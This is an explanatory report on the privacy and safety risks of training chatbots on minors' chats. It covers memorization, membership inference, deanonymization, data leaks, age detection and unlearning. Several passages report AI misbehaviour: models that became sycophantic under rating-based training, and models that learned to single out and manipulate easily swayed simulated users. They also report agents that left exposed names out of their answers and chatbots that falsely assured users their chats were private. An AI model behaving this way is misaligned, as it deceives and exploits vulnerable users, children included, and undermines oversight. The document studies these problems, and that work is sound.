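Training on users' ratings can encourage sycophancy, and in 2025 it seems to have done so in ChatGPT. On 25 April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and three days later began to withdraw it because the model had become far too eager to please. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down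 ratings. It believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI thought the ratings were only one of several changes that had combined to cause the problem. Its checks also failed. The model did well in standard tests, and the users who tried it before the launch seemed to like it, but their approval was a poor safeguard because the fault consisted of winning users' approval. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, and OpenAI released the model anyway.

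In simplified form, such training looks for answers with the highest value of

expert score + *w* × predicted user rating,

where *w* is the weight the company gives to users. Suppose a 12-year-old asks for help with ratios. An answer that finishes her worksheet gets 0.4 from experts and 0.9 from her, and an answer that makes her do the next step gets 0.8 and 0.5 (these numbers are invented). If *w* is below 1, training favours the answer that teaches her. If it is above 1, training favours the one that does her homework. Nobody has to intend the change, and the child will be happier with the result.

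In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate the users for better ratings. When only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving well with everyone else. Filtering out bad answers during training helped in some cases but in others made the manipulation subtler.

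The users in that experiment were simulated, so it doesn't show that a commercial chatbot would do the same to children. But minors could easily be such a group, because they are a minority of users and perhaps easier to please with flattery. A company that checked only average results across its users might miss the problem. Better age recognition could add to the danger, because a model that can identify 13-year-olds can learn what works on them.

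*SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 models on questions from young people and found a hint of the same tension. Models that scored higher for interactivity tended to score lower for age-appropriateness, with a correlation of −0.48. This doesn't show that one causes the other, or that ratings had anything to do with it, but it suggests that a company can't assume an engaging chatbot is suitable for young people.

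Children's ratings still contain useful information. A thumbs-down often means that an answer was confusing or frightening, and a reviewer can find out which. The danger comes from automatically rewarding the model for each thumbs-up. It would be safer to use minors' ratings to find answers worth checking, then let teachers or psychologists decide which are good. For schoolwork, a company could also test whether the child can solve a similar problem afterwards, since children can like an explanation without learning from it.

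### What could replace minors' everyday chats

**Examples written by experts** are the most direct way to teach a chatbot good answers. A child psychologist knows better than a 10-year-old what a reply about self-harm should contain. But experts are slow and expensive, and they are not as good at anticipating what minors will ask. Yu and colleagues found seven risks in real chats that were missing from a list researchers had carefully compiled.

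Synthetic dialogues are cheap to produce and can cover rare dangers, but the children in them don't talk like real children. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (Bunzeck and Padovani, 2026) compared dialogues written by GPT-4 with transcripts of real speech. The vocabulary was similar, but fragments such as "the red one" or "no, wait" made up 31% to 46% of what real speakers said and less than 5% of what synthetic speakers said, except in dialogues with two-year-olds. Synthetic speakers also stuck much more closely to what the other person had just said.

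These were spoken conversations, mostly between children and adults, so typed chats may differ. But a classifier trained on well-organised messages could misread a real teenager who mentions cutting herself halfway through a complaint about maths. That may partly explain why the classifier trained only on synthetic data in the YouthSafe study raised more false alarms.

Bunzeck and Padovani propose fine-tuning a small model on real dialogues and using it to generate more realistic ones. In a pilot, its output was statistically closer to natural speech. A company could do this with a few thousand conversations used with consent, without training its main chatbot on them. The small model might still reproduce something a child said, unless the company trained it with a privacy guarantee.

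AI models refused to write some of the worst scenarios for the YouthSafe dataset, including simulated child abuse, and the researchers decided for ethical reasons not to write them by hand. A classifier may therefore have the fewest examples of the most serious dangers. Ordinary chats won't necessarily supply these examples, since such cases are rare and a company that found one should probably report it rather than add it to a dataset.

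Research archives contain real children's words, collected with permission, but they are tiny by AI standards. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) puts the English part of CHILDES, the main archive of children's conversations, at about 29 million words, while large language models learn from trillions. BabyView, a newer collection of video from children's homes, has about 1,500 hours, but the children are between 6 months and 3 years old, too young to use a chatbot.

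Archives of children's speech are small too. OpenAI trained the first version of Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio. Yu, Yao and colleagues released about 400 hours of Mandarin speech for a competition because researchers had no sizable open collection of children's speech (*The SLT 2021 children speech recognition challenge*, 2020). Getman, Grósz and colleagues offered competitors 10,334 recordings of single Norwegian words from 44 speakers (*Non-native Children's Automatic Speech Assessment Challenge (NOCASA)*, 2025). The Gates Foundation had to combine material from several existing archives for a competition that ended in April 2026, according to *Edge Phoneme Recognition for Children's Speech through Age-Aware Training* (2026).

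The MyST results show that a few hundred hours of children's speech can be enough to fine-tune a model that has already learned from adults. Archives of children's speech are less useful for rare accents, speech disorders and languages that few researchers study. Companies also may not be allowed to use them. The families in the PEDBench study allowed researchers to test commercial models on their children's recordings, but not to publish the recordings.

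**Paid panels** would avoid both problems, because a company could recruit the children it needs and ask for the permission it wants. The YouthSafe study was in effect a very small panel. Each participant received a $15 gift card and shared about 23 conversations on average. At the same rate, 10,000 teenagers would provide about 230,000 conversations for $150,000 in gift cards. Staff time would cost far more, since the researchers held a video call with every participant, but the total would still be small for a company that trains large models.

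A paid panel of children would still underrepresent those from troubled homes, and it would be unethical to pay a child to be in distress. The panel could therefore replace most of the everyday data on children's speech and schoolwork, but only some of the data on abuse and self-harm.

**Reviewing chats without training on them** is the most promising way to learn about those cases. Staff would write new examples of the failures they found, as they could with chats flagged by a classifier, and delete the originals. Yu and colleagues found their seven new risks in only 344 conversations. Arif and colleagues did something similar with public posts in which parents and teachers described what children ask. They rewrote each question so that it no longer identified a particular child.

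In a review, a stranger still has to read the chats and may overlook a warning sign that a classifier would have learned to catch from thousands of examples. A company could start with a review and train a separate classifier on real chats only if the classifier kept making mistakes after training on invented examples. Those mistakes would be specific evidence that the company needed the chats, which California's law and the European balancing test require.

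## What a trained model can reveal or infer about a child

A company that keeps minors' chats and trains models on them exposes those minors to four risks that people often confuse. A model may repeat a child's words to someone else. An outsider may work out that the company trained on a particular child's chats. The stored chats may leak, or someone may misuse them. The company or one of its models may build a profile of the child.

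A model can repeat a child's words, or reveal that it learned from them, only if it was trained on them. Stored chats can leak even if the company holding them has never trained a model. A model can also profile a child from her chats without being trained on them, though training on many minors' chats can teach it what influences minors in general. A ban on training would therefore do little to prevent leaks of stored chats and would only partly limit profiling.

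### Repeating a child's words

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorization, in which a model's weights hold a piece of the training data in some form, from extraction, in which the model reproduces that piece in its output. A model may have memorized the homework chat even if no one ever finds a prompt that makes the model reproduce it.

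*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) reviews early research on extracting training data from language models. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce passages of its training data, some of them sensitive. In 2023 they showed that models memorize more when they are larger, when a text appears more often in training, and when the prompt supplies more of the surrounding text. The same year Nasr and colleagues extracted gigabytes of training data from various models. They also found a way around the training that normally keeps ChatGPT from reproducing such data.

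Newer models also memorize training data, and Cooper writes that some, both downloadable and commercial, hold enormous amounts of copyrighted text. He and his colleagues extracted a nearly word-for-word copy of the first Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B, one of Meta's downloadable models. Standard extraction methods seldom get chatbots to reproduce their training data, but further fine-tuning can make them do so. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training.

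The results for books show how much text a model can memorize, but they are a poor guide to how likely it is to memorize any one child's chat, because a famous novel appears on the web many times, whole and in quotation, while the chat exists in one copy.

Fine-tuning on private messages is a closer comparison. Al Sahili and colleagues fine-tuned two small downloadable models on about 14,500 emails from the energy company Enron, with 2,000 emails containing phone numbers mixed in. They then gave each model the text that came before a phone number and checked whether it produced the exact number.

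The table gives the share of numbers each model got right, by how often the email had appeared in training.

| Model | Once | Twice | Three times | Four times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (1 billion weights) | 34% | 38% | 68% | 65% | 74% |
| Qwen (1.5 billion weights) | 45% | 61% | 88% | 90% | 94% |

An attacker could often tell which answers to trust, because the models assigned a higher probability to a correct number than to a wrong one about 91% of the time.

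The rates would probably be lower for a typical chat. The Enron emails have been public for about two decades, so the models may have been trained on some of the numbers before the experiment. An attacker would also have to know fairly precisely what the child typed before the secret. A stranger wouldn't know that, but a classmate or parent with a screenshot of part of the conversation might.

The experiment also trained the models to predict the writers' words. When a company fine-tunes a model to predict only the answers, the model is less likely to reveal the user's messages. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, a 2026 paper on bots that carry out set tasks, claims that such models don't memorize their input at all, because training never requires them to produce it. That is probably too strong, since the input still affects how the weights change.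 But most of the risk in this case comes from answers that repeat the child's details.

Researchers usually call a model's output extraction only if it matches at least 50 tokens of the training text, or about 37 words. Cooper's article mainly criticizes a paper that reported fine-tuned models reproducing up to 85–90% of a book, but counted matches as short as five words. Many of those could be coincidence.

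The same caution applies to children's chats. A model that writes "my dad slept in the car" has most likely produced a plausible sentence. But a 37-word threshold is too high to protect a child, because a phone number or a true secret with her name attached can be far shorter.

Addae and colleagues point out that research on language model privacy has concentrated on general-purpose systems. The case that models will repeat children's words is therefore mostly an extrapolation from books, news articles and adults' emails. It seems safe to assume that the mechanism is the same, because a model learns to predict a child's sentence in the same way as an adult's. But models could repeat children's words more or less often than adults' words.

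### One mention and forty

Suppose Ana mentions Linden Street School once, in a chat about ratios, and Bea starts forty chats by giving her full name and the same school.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, after inserting book passages, biographies and chats into the data between zero and 256 times. The risk of memorization depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the whole training set. On that finding, Bea's forty mentions in 500 billion tokens carry roughly the same risk as eight mentions in 100 billion, and Ana's single mention carries much less.

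Relative frequency also helps explain why fine-tuning is dangerous. One mention in a fine-tuning set of 10 million tokens is as frequent as 10,000 mentions in a pretraining set of 100 billion. The comparison is rough because memorization works somewhat differently in pretraining and fine-tuning, but it is consistent with the finding that models recovered phone numbers after a single appearance.

Wei and colleagues found that models can forget sensitive text that appears early in training and is never repeated. Chats used for fine-tuning come near the end, leaving little further training in which the model could forget them.

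Companies often remove duplicate documents before training, but that wouldn't help Bea because her forty chats are all about different things and only the introduction repeats. A model could learn to follow her name with the name of her school, so an attacker might need only her name as a prompt. The model would be much less likely to learn what she said in any one chat.

An attacker would probably have to supply much of Ana's story to extract the rest. Hundreds of other pupils mentioning her school would add little to her risk, because the model would learn the school's name without connecting it to her.

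A company could reduce the risk to Bea with little effort by using only a few chats from each child, or by removing the introductions. It would need to know which chats came from the same account, which is difficult if it has already separated chats from accounts to protect privacy.

### Telling whether a company used a child's chat

A membership test tries to establish whether a particular text was in a model's training data. It relies on models tending to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on.

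Learning that an ordinary chat was used in training reveals little about a child, since anyone who leaves the training setting on can assume that the company may use their conversations. But if a company trains a classifier on chats from teenagers who have hurt themselves, learning that a boy's chat was in the dataset reveals that he has hurt himself.

These tests mostly fail on large models. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes this to larger training sets and fewer passes over them, so each text leaves less of a trace in the model. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) adds that texts inside and outside the training set look much alike. Al Sahili and colleagues describe a benchmark in which the tests often did little better than guessing.

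Some of the earlier successes in identifying training texts were illusory. Testers had compared texts from before a model's training with texts written later, and a simple program could tell the two groups apart by their words, without using the model. But a minority of texts can be clearly identified, so a weak average result doesn't guarantee that every child's chat is hidden.

Fine-tuned models are significantly more vulnerable to membership inference, according to *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026). LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added weights, may reduce memorization, but Al Sahili and colleagues used it and still extracted phone numbers from their models. A self-harm classifier fine-tuned on a few thousand real chats deserves more testing than a general chatbot, because its dataset is small and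 exposure could harm the children in it. The classifier can't recite a chat, but it may still reveal that a child's chat was in its training data. Researchers were running membership tests on classifiers before they turned to large language models.

A company can't substitute membership tests, which check whether a text was in the training data, for extraction tests, or the reverse. Al Sahili and colleagues cite work in which a text's vulnerability to membership tests did not correspond to how easily anyone could extract it.

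Weak tests protect children from snoops, but they also make it hard to catch a company that has broken a promise not to train on minors' chats. An auditor can get further by testing many chats together. Suppose training raises the average probability that a model gives each token in a chat by δ = 0.002, while chats differ from one another with a standard deviation of σ = 0.1 (both figures are invented). In a single chat nobody could see the shift. If the auditor compares *n* chats that the company may have used with *n* similar chats that it could not have used, the expected difference in standard errors is

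*z* = δ / (σ√(2/*n*)).

With 40,000 chats in each group, *z* is about 2.8, which chance would rarely produce. The auditor could then show that the company had trained on minors' chats, but not whether it had used Ana's. Comparison chats that differ from the suspect chats only in not having been used would be hard to find. If the suspect chats were a year older, the auditor might mistake a difference in slang for evidence of training.

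### Why removing names is not enough

As the homework chat showed, a filter can catch a phone number but not a story that is enough on its own to identify the child. Language models have made such stories easier to trace. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined 24 of the interviews with scientists, using widely available models that could search the web. The models linked six of the interviews to specific scientific works and so to the works' authors, in some cases to a single person.

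*AgentDoxx* (2026) tested masking, in which software blanks out the names of people, places and organisations. In a sample of transcripts that AI agents had been able to identify without masking, at least one agent still identified 85.3% after masking. The share of all transcripts at risk must be lower, because the sample left out those the agents couldn't identify even without masking. The experiment also showed that an agent may withhold from its final answer a name that its searches have already exposed, so checking only the answer can mislead.

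AI agents can identify people by combining clues that seem harmless separately. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the Netflix Prize data, a set of film ratings released without customers' names. In the version of the test with the least information, agents recovered 79.2% of identities, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method. Agents also named specific people from redacted chatbot conversations by checking details against public sources. In a separate test, they sometimes linked records to individuals without being asked to.

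Separating chats from accounts may not stop someone from linking Bea's forty chats to each other. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) sets up a benchmark for this kind of linking, using real prompts from public collections of chats. It treats prompts in languages other than English as trivial to re-identify, because so few users in the data wrote them. A child who writes in Welsh to a service used mostly in English would be easy to re-identify for the same reason. Once someone has linked her chats, a school named in one, a swimming club in another and her brother's name in a third may be enough to find her.

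The people in Li's study were professional scientists, whose publications could be found by searching. There is usually less public information about a 12-year-old, though some may appear in a school newsletter or a grandmother's posts. A stranger trying to identify a child from a chat would therefore probably succeed less often than Li did.

But experiments with web searches don't measure the risk from neighbours and classmates, who may recognise a family without searching for anything.

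### Leaks and sales of stored chats

The most direct evidence about minors comes from stored chats. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) describes an investigation by The Verge into a talking toy. A security researcher, Sammy Azdoufal, was able to access 13 million conversations and more than 31,000 children's profiles. He searched the database for "suicide" and found passages in which users asked about death. The service had also stored photographs of children and short audio recordings at publicly accessible web addresses.

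A reporter who bought one of the robots asked it whether it shared what it heard. It replied, "Your secrets are safe with me." Azdoufal had a full transcript of their conversation within minutes.

General AI services have had similar failures. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that 302.ai left more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information in exposed storage, though nobody has confirmed that a malicious outsider took them. Neither exposure depended on a model having memorized anything.

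A company can also legally transfer chats to a new owner. Character.AI, the companion chatbot company, went into bankruptcy in 2026 and put its platform up for auction. In November, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale. The sale covered the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026).

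Each chat in the Character.AI sale would come with the user's profile and IP address, Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. The states objected that the deal did not limit what the buyer could do with the data. The bid at the time was $10 million, according to Hong (2026) in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*.

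When users asked Character.AI's chatbot whether their conversations were private, it answered that it would share nothing without their permission, according to a Justice Department filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). The department called the company's privacy policy ambiguous. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026), an announcement for Oregon's attorney general, reports that the court, at the states' urging, ordered the appointment of an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of chats or AI assets.

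On 2 December Character.ai named a winning bidder, which offered more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promised that no under-18 accounts or their data would go to the buyer. It described the deal as the sale of a working platform, with chats included so that users could keep their histories. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

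If the court approves those terms, they will protect minors who gave their real ages, but the chats of a 15-year-old who registered as 25 will be transferred with the adults' chats. The company didn't say in its announcement what will happen to the minors' chats that aren't transferred.

The buyer in Character.AI's bankruptcy sale would also get the company's AI models. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) argued that the court should find out before the sale whether the company built those models on data it had no right to use. If the company trained them on minors' chats, the buyer would get whatever the models learned from those chats, even without the chats themselves.

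Chats can be leaked or sold even if they are never used for training, but training gives a company a reason to keep them longer and copy them to more places. Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years if users allow training, compared with 30 days if they opt out.

### Profiles of one child and knowledge of many

According to Constantin, Character.AI's sale also included the risk scores it had assigned to flagged users. A company may have good reasons to score users for risk, but those scores are profiles of the users, and they can still exist after the safety team that made them is gone.

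An existing model can profile a child by taking her chats as input and listing what it infers, without being trained on them. Eiliko's service did something like this, recording users' ages, birthdays, relationships and personality traits. TechSpot quotes the entry for a 52-year-old woman, in which the service recorded that she found it hard to trust family members and felt isolated.

The accuracy of such a profile depends on the trait. Models can often recognise a minor who never gives an age, at least in the artificial dialogues that Zhang and colleagues used. A child may reveal her location directly by naming her school, or narrow it down by mentioning a local bus route or a snow day. Claims about personality are much harder to check. A company that wrongly records a boy as unstable may treat him accordingly, and he may never find out.

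A model can learn a profile of one person from its training data. Wei and colleagues included chats with usernames in their experiment because, in early trials, even small models trained on chat histories indirectly revealed the speakers' personas, such as their circumstances and interests. The personas in those chats were invented, and no children were involved. A model trained on a child's chats might favour true answers about her without ever repeating a sentence she wrote. Removing usernames before training should weaken the link between the child and the profile, but not if she repeatedly gives her name in the chats.

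A model can also learn about **children as a group**. A model trained on a million minors' chats and ratings might learn that 13-year-olds stay longer when a chatbot says it will miss them. Deleting one child's chats would barely change that pattern, and a company could use it on children new to the chatbot.

The evidence that models would learn this from real children is indirect. In the experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, models learned to single out easily manipulated users, but those users were simulated.

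A parent can ask a company to delete a false or intrusive profile of her son, but she has no comparable remedy for the patterns a model has learned about 13-year-olds in general. Removing names from the training data doesn't remove those patterns, and differential privacy, which limits what a model can reveal about any one person, is designed to let the model learn about groups. Some of these patterns can help protect children, so a regulator that wanted to prevent their misuse would have to restrict how companies use them.

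## Leaving minors' data out, and taking it out later

Data exclusion means removing minors' chats before training starts. Its success depends on how well the company can identify those chats. If the company misses one, or a parent withdraws consent after training, it has to remove the chat's influence from the finished model, which is much harder.

### How a company sorts its users

The easiest evidence of age to get is the birth date a user typed at sign-up, followed by the type of account, such as a supervised family account or a school workspace. These identify minors who told the truth or whose parents set up the account. To find the others, a company can ask for proof of age, usually a selfie or an identity document, or run age prediction in the background. It then labels each account and removes the chats of everyone labelled a minor before engineers assemble the training set.

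A company needs to apply the age labels before it separates chats from accounts, because afterward it can't tell which chats to drop. Labels also change. If a 15-year-old signs up as an adult in January and the system identifies him as a minor in March, the company should drop his earlier chats too, but it can do so only if it hasn't yet trained on them. A waiting period before training would give parents time to change their minds and the detector time to identify minors.

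### What companies do now

OpenAI began predicting the ages of ChatGPT users in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system uses how long an account has existed, when the user is active, how use changes over time and what age the user gave. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists general topics of conversation. Since August, users who give an age of 13 to 17, or whose estimated age is under 18, are automatically placed in a separate version described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). If the estimate is uncertain, the system applies the teenage protections.

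Those protections limit sensitive content, and OpenAI shows no advertising to users it predicts are under 18. Training is a separate setting that remains on by default. OpenAI could presumably use the same prediction to turn training off for these users.

OpenAI admits that its predictions are imperfect but gives no error rate in either account of the system. The only figure is second-hand, from Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. The system also classes some adults as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage version who felt that proving their age would invade their privacy.

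Google estimates YouTube users' ages from what they watch, according to ABC News' *Social media companies are trying harder to know which users are kids* (2026). Meta looks at birthday posts, friends, login times, and height and bone structure in photos. In March 2026, Anthropic, which admits only adults, still relied on users to report their own age, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). In June it gave itself the right to demand an identity document "in certain circumstances", according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5*. Anthropic also tells organisations that build products for minors on its models to consider verifying users' ages.

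The most detailed public numbers are limits that Meta must meet, not measurements of how well its system works. In August 2026 Meta settled a child-safety case with 51 attorneys general, and EFF (2026) reproduces the terms for Facebook and Instagram. Within a year, the age checks Meta buys from other companies must mistake no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults. Meta's own methods may miss up to 7% and 14% of these groups in the first year, then 5% and 10% in the second.

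These limits don't count minors who cheat, such as a boy whose older brother takes the selfie for him. They also don't cap how many adults Meta may mistake for minors, and a company can meet almost any limit on missed minors by flagging enough adults. Adults flagged by mistake can appeal.

New York's rules for social media, which take effect in January 2027, limit how often age checks can mistake minors for adults, with a separate limit for each of five age groups. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release* gives the limits as ranging from 0.1% for children 7 and under to 15% for 17-year-olds. The limits loosen with age because a 17-year-old is much harder to tell from an adult than a 7-year-old is.

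### Estimating age from a voice

Young children often talk to AI systems instead of typing. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) played recordings of 278 American children aged 5 to 11 to general-purpose models that accept audio. They asked the models whether each speaker was over 13, whether they were over 18, and how old they were. Depending on the model and the recordings, between 2.5% and 42.5% of the answers put a child over 13.

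The models misjudged children's ages more often without the sound. Given 30-second transcripts of 8- to 11-year-olds talking to a science tutor, Gemini and GPT-4o each judged more than half of the children to be over 13. Given audio of the same speech, Gemini made that mistake 11.6% of the time and GPT-4o 2.5%. Many voice products still turn speech into text before a language model receives it, which discards the best evidence of age. Typed chats never contain that evidence, though they may contain other clues, such as a mention of a teacher.

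Stewart and colleagues also came across three faults that would have disabled an age check without setting off an alarm:

- A software library garbled the recordings on their way to Gemini. The model received an unreadable string of characters and still gave confident answers, describing children with an average age of 7.4 as having mature adult voices. Its average estimate was 36.8 years. After the team updated the library, its estimate for one 7-year-old fell from 48 to 7.
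- OpenAI retired the model they were testing and replaced it with one that refused all 924 requests to say whether a child was over 13. A product that treats a refusal as "child" would have let no children through, while one that treats it as "adult" would have let all of them through.
- Models contradicted themselves. In 3.2% of paired answers, a model said that a speaker was over 18 but not over 13.

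Gemini wrongly classified children as over 13 in only 6.1% of its answers to recordings with added noise, but across 27 answers per child, it misclassified 68% of the children at least once. A company that excludes a user's chats only while the latest check classifies the user as a child would therefore let many children's chats into its training data. Once a check has flagged an account as a child's, the company should keep excluding it until better evidence shows that the user is an adult. Requiring two answers to agree before treating a speaker as over 13 cut the error rate below 3% in ten of twelve tests.

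The study used general-purpose models, some now outdated, and mostly short clips. Purpose-built classifiers can do considerably better. Every speaker was under 13, so the study couldn't measure how many adults the models would misclassify as children.

### The arithmetic of exclusion

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors. Its detector catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. If the company excludes every flagged user's data from training, it excludes 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so a third of the people excluded are adults. It keeps data from 855,000 adults and 10,000 minors. Minors fall from 10% to about 1.2% of the users in the training data, but if each of those 10,000 has 100 conversations a year, the company still trains on a million conversations with minors.

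In general, if there are *M* minors and *A* adults, and the detector catches a share *c* of the minors and wrongly flags a share *f* of the adults, minors make up

*M*(1 − *c*) / [*M*(1 − *c*) + *A*(1 − *f*)]

of the users whose chats remain. A company can make the detector stricter by flagging accounts on weaker evidence. The table compares the example with two other settings of the same detector, using invented error rates.

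| Setting | Minors caught | Adults wrongly flagged | Minors left in | Adults dropped | Minors' share of users kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 70% | 1% | 30,000 | 9,000 | 3.3% |
| Example | 90% | 5% | 10,000 | 45,000 | 1.2% |
| Stricter | 98% | 20% | 2,000 | 180,000 | 0.3% |

Moving from the looser setting to the example removes fewer than two additional adults for each additional minor, but moving from the example to the stricter setting removes about 17, because the minors who remain are the ones most like adults.

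**A company can use a much stricter threshold for training than for content**, and it doesn't need to ask anyone for proof. An adult wrongly placed in a teenage version loses features and may have to upload a passport to get them back, while one wrongly left out of training loses nothing she would notice. The company does lose a fifth of its adults' chats, and the model gets somewhat worse for adults who write like teenagers or who, like teachers, often talk about school.

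### Detectors need examples of children

A company that wants to exclude minors' data may need minors' data to do it. A system for detecting minors learns from examples of both minors and adults, and measuring how many minors it misses requires testing it on people known to be minors.

The Meta settlement requires the company to delete most of the data it holds on users it knows are under 13, but lets it keep what it needs to develop, train and test a model that finds such users. Meta may not use that data for advertising, marketing or "algorithmic optimization". According to ComplexDiscovery, the attorneys general promised not to sue Meta under COPPA or similar state laws over data kept solely for the model, and Meta's duty to build the model depends on that promise. The FTC made no such promise, and other companies can't rely on the one the states made.

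Data on children a company has already identified as minors is also a poor sample for testing a detector. It leaves out the children the company missed, so the detector will look more accurate than it is.

A company could recruit a few thousand volunteer families, confirm the children's ages, and ask permission to use their accounts to train and test its age detector. That would be enough to estimate the detector's error rate without using every child's chats. A total ban on training with minors' data would forbid this, but a rule that allowed such training only for safety would probably permit it.

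### Checking everyone's age

Excluding minors also means estimating every adult's age. Estimates often come as a range, and a range of 15 to 19 doesn't show whether somebody is 18 or older, so the service may then ask for an identity document. Collecting these documents creates a new risk that they will leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at one of its contractors may have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users, which the contractor had used to review age appeals.

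OpenAI sends users who want to prove their age to Persona, an outside company that deletes the selfie or document they submit within seven days. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. This limits what OpenAI learns about users, but they still have to trust Persona.

American law used to make the problem worse, because a company might have needed a parent's consent before checking whether a user was a child. In its *COPPA* enforcement policy statement of February 2026, the FTC promised not to sue general-purpose services for collecting personal information to determine users' ages without parental consent. To qualify, services must use the information only for that purpose, delete it promptly and take reasonable steps to ensure that the method is fairly accurate. The FTC can withdraw the promise, and it didn't clearly say whether a company may keep the information to train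 a better age detector.

For training, though, a company can avoid most of the extra data collection. It can estimate users' ages from the chats and login times it already holds, and exclude doubtful accounts without asking their owners to prove their age. The company would still be profiling every user, which some adults will reasonably dislike. A single opt-in rule for everyone would avoid the profiling, but minors could then opt in by posing as adults.

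### Borrowed accounts and other people's children

Even a system that identified every account holder's age correctly would miss many children. If a 9-year-old borrows his mother's tablet, his questions are saved under her name. If she has proved her age, OpenAI no longer runs age prediction on the account, so that system would not flag him. Shared smart speakers have the same problem because people of different ages use one account.

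A company can judge each conversation as well as each account, and leave out a chat that reads like a child's even if a verified adult owns the account. The detector has less evidence in a single chat than in months of behaviour, so it will make more mistakes, but wrongly dropping an adult's chat does little harm.

Children who appear in adults' chats are harder to protect. Suppose a father describes his daughter's eating disorder and asks how to talk to her, or a teacher pastes in 30 pupils' essays, with their names, and asks for comments. The system correctly labels both users as adults and keeps the chats. The company could drop every chat that discusses a child, but it would then lose most of the data that could teach a model to help parents and teachers. A better compromise would be to remove names and schools and drop the chats in which a child could still be identified, though this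 has the weaknesses of any filter that looks for identifiers.

### Why deleting a log does not change a model

Each time a company trains on a chat, it changes the weights slightly. In simplified form,

new weights = old weights − η × *g*,

where *g* is the gradient, which records how the model's error on the chat responds to each weight, and η sets the size of the step. The company needs the chat to calculate *g*. Afterwards the model runs on the new weights and never consults the chat, so deleting the file has no effect on it.

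The company could reverse the step by adding η × *g* back only if that step had been the last one. Training continued from the changed weights, so the chat made every later step slightly different. Adding η × *g* back doesn't remove those later differences.

### Retraining

To remove a chat's influence by retraining, a company deletes the chat from the dataset, resets the model's weights and repeats the whole training process. In its 2024 analysis of AB 2877, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told lawmakers that this was the only way to remove data from a trained model. The committee cited an estimate that GPT-4 had taken four to seven months to train, so a company is unlikely to retrain a model like it at one family's request.

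The committee overstated how hard it is to remove a chat from a trained model. A company that saves copies of its model during training can go back to the last copy made before it used the chat. If it used the chat only in fine-tuning, it can keep the pretrained model and repeat just the later stages, which cost far less. Training a small self-harm classifier is the most sensitive use of minors' chats, but it is also one of the easiest to reverse because retraining may take only hours. A company could rebuild the classifier every month without the chats of families who had withdrawn.

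*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to plan for removal before training. A company splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines the models' predictions. To remove one person's data, the company retrains only the model trained on that data. With 20 equal parts, that is about a twentieth of the work of retraining them all. The method suits classifiers better than large chatbots, because a language model trained on a twentieth of the data would be much weaker.

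The committee's claim that a model cannot forget data was close to right for a large chatbot pretrained on the chats, since full retraining is still the only dependable way to remove their influence. The committee relied on a 2023 news article about forgetting with "virtually impossible" in its headline, but left out "virtually". Its advice that lawmakers protect data before it enters a model has held up better than its technical claim.

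### Approximate unlearning

Unlearning tries to reach the same result by adjusting the finished model. One common method reverses the aim of training on the text the model should forget. The company looks for weights that lower

error on text to keep − λ × error on text to forget,

where λ sets how hard it pushes the model to forget. If λ is too low, the model still knows the text. If it is too high, the model gets worse at everything similar, such as other children's questions about ratios. Other methods train the model to refuse, or to give a harmless answer instead.

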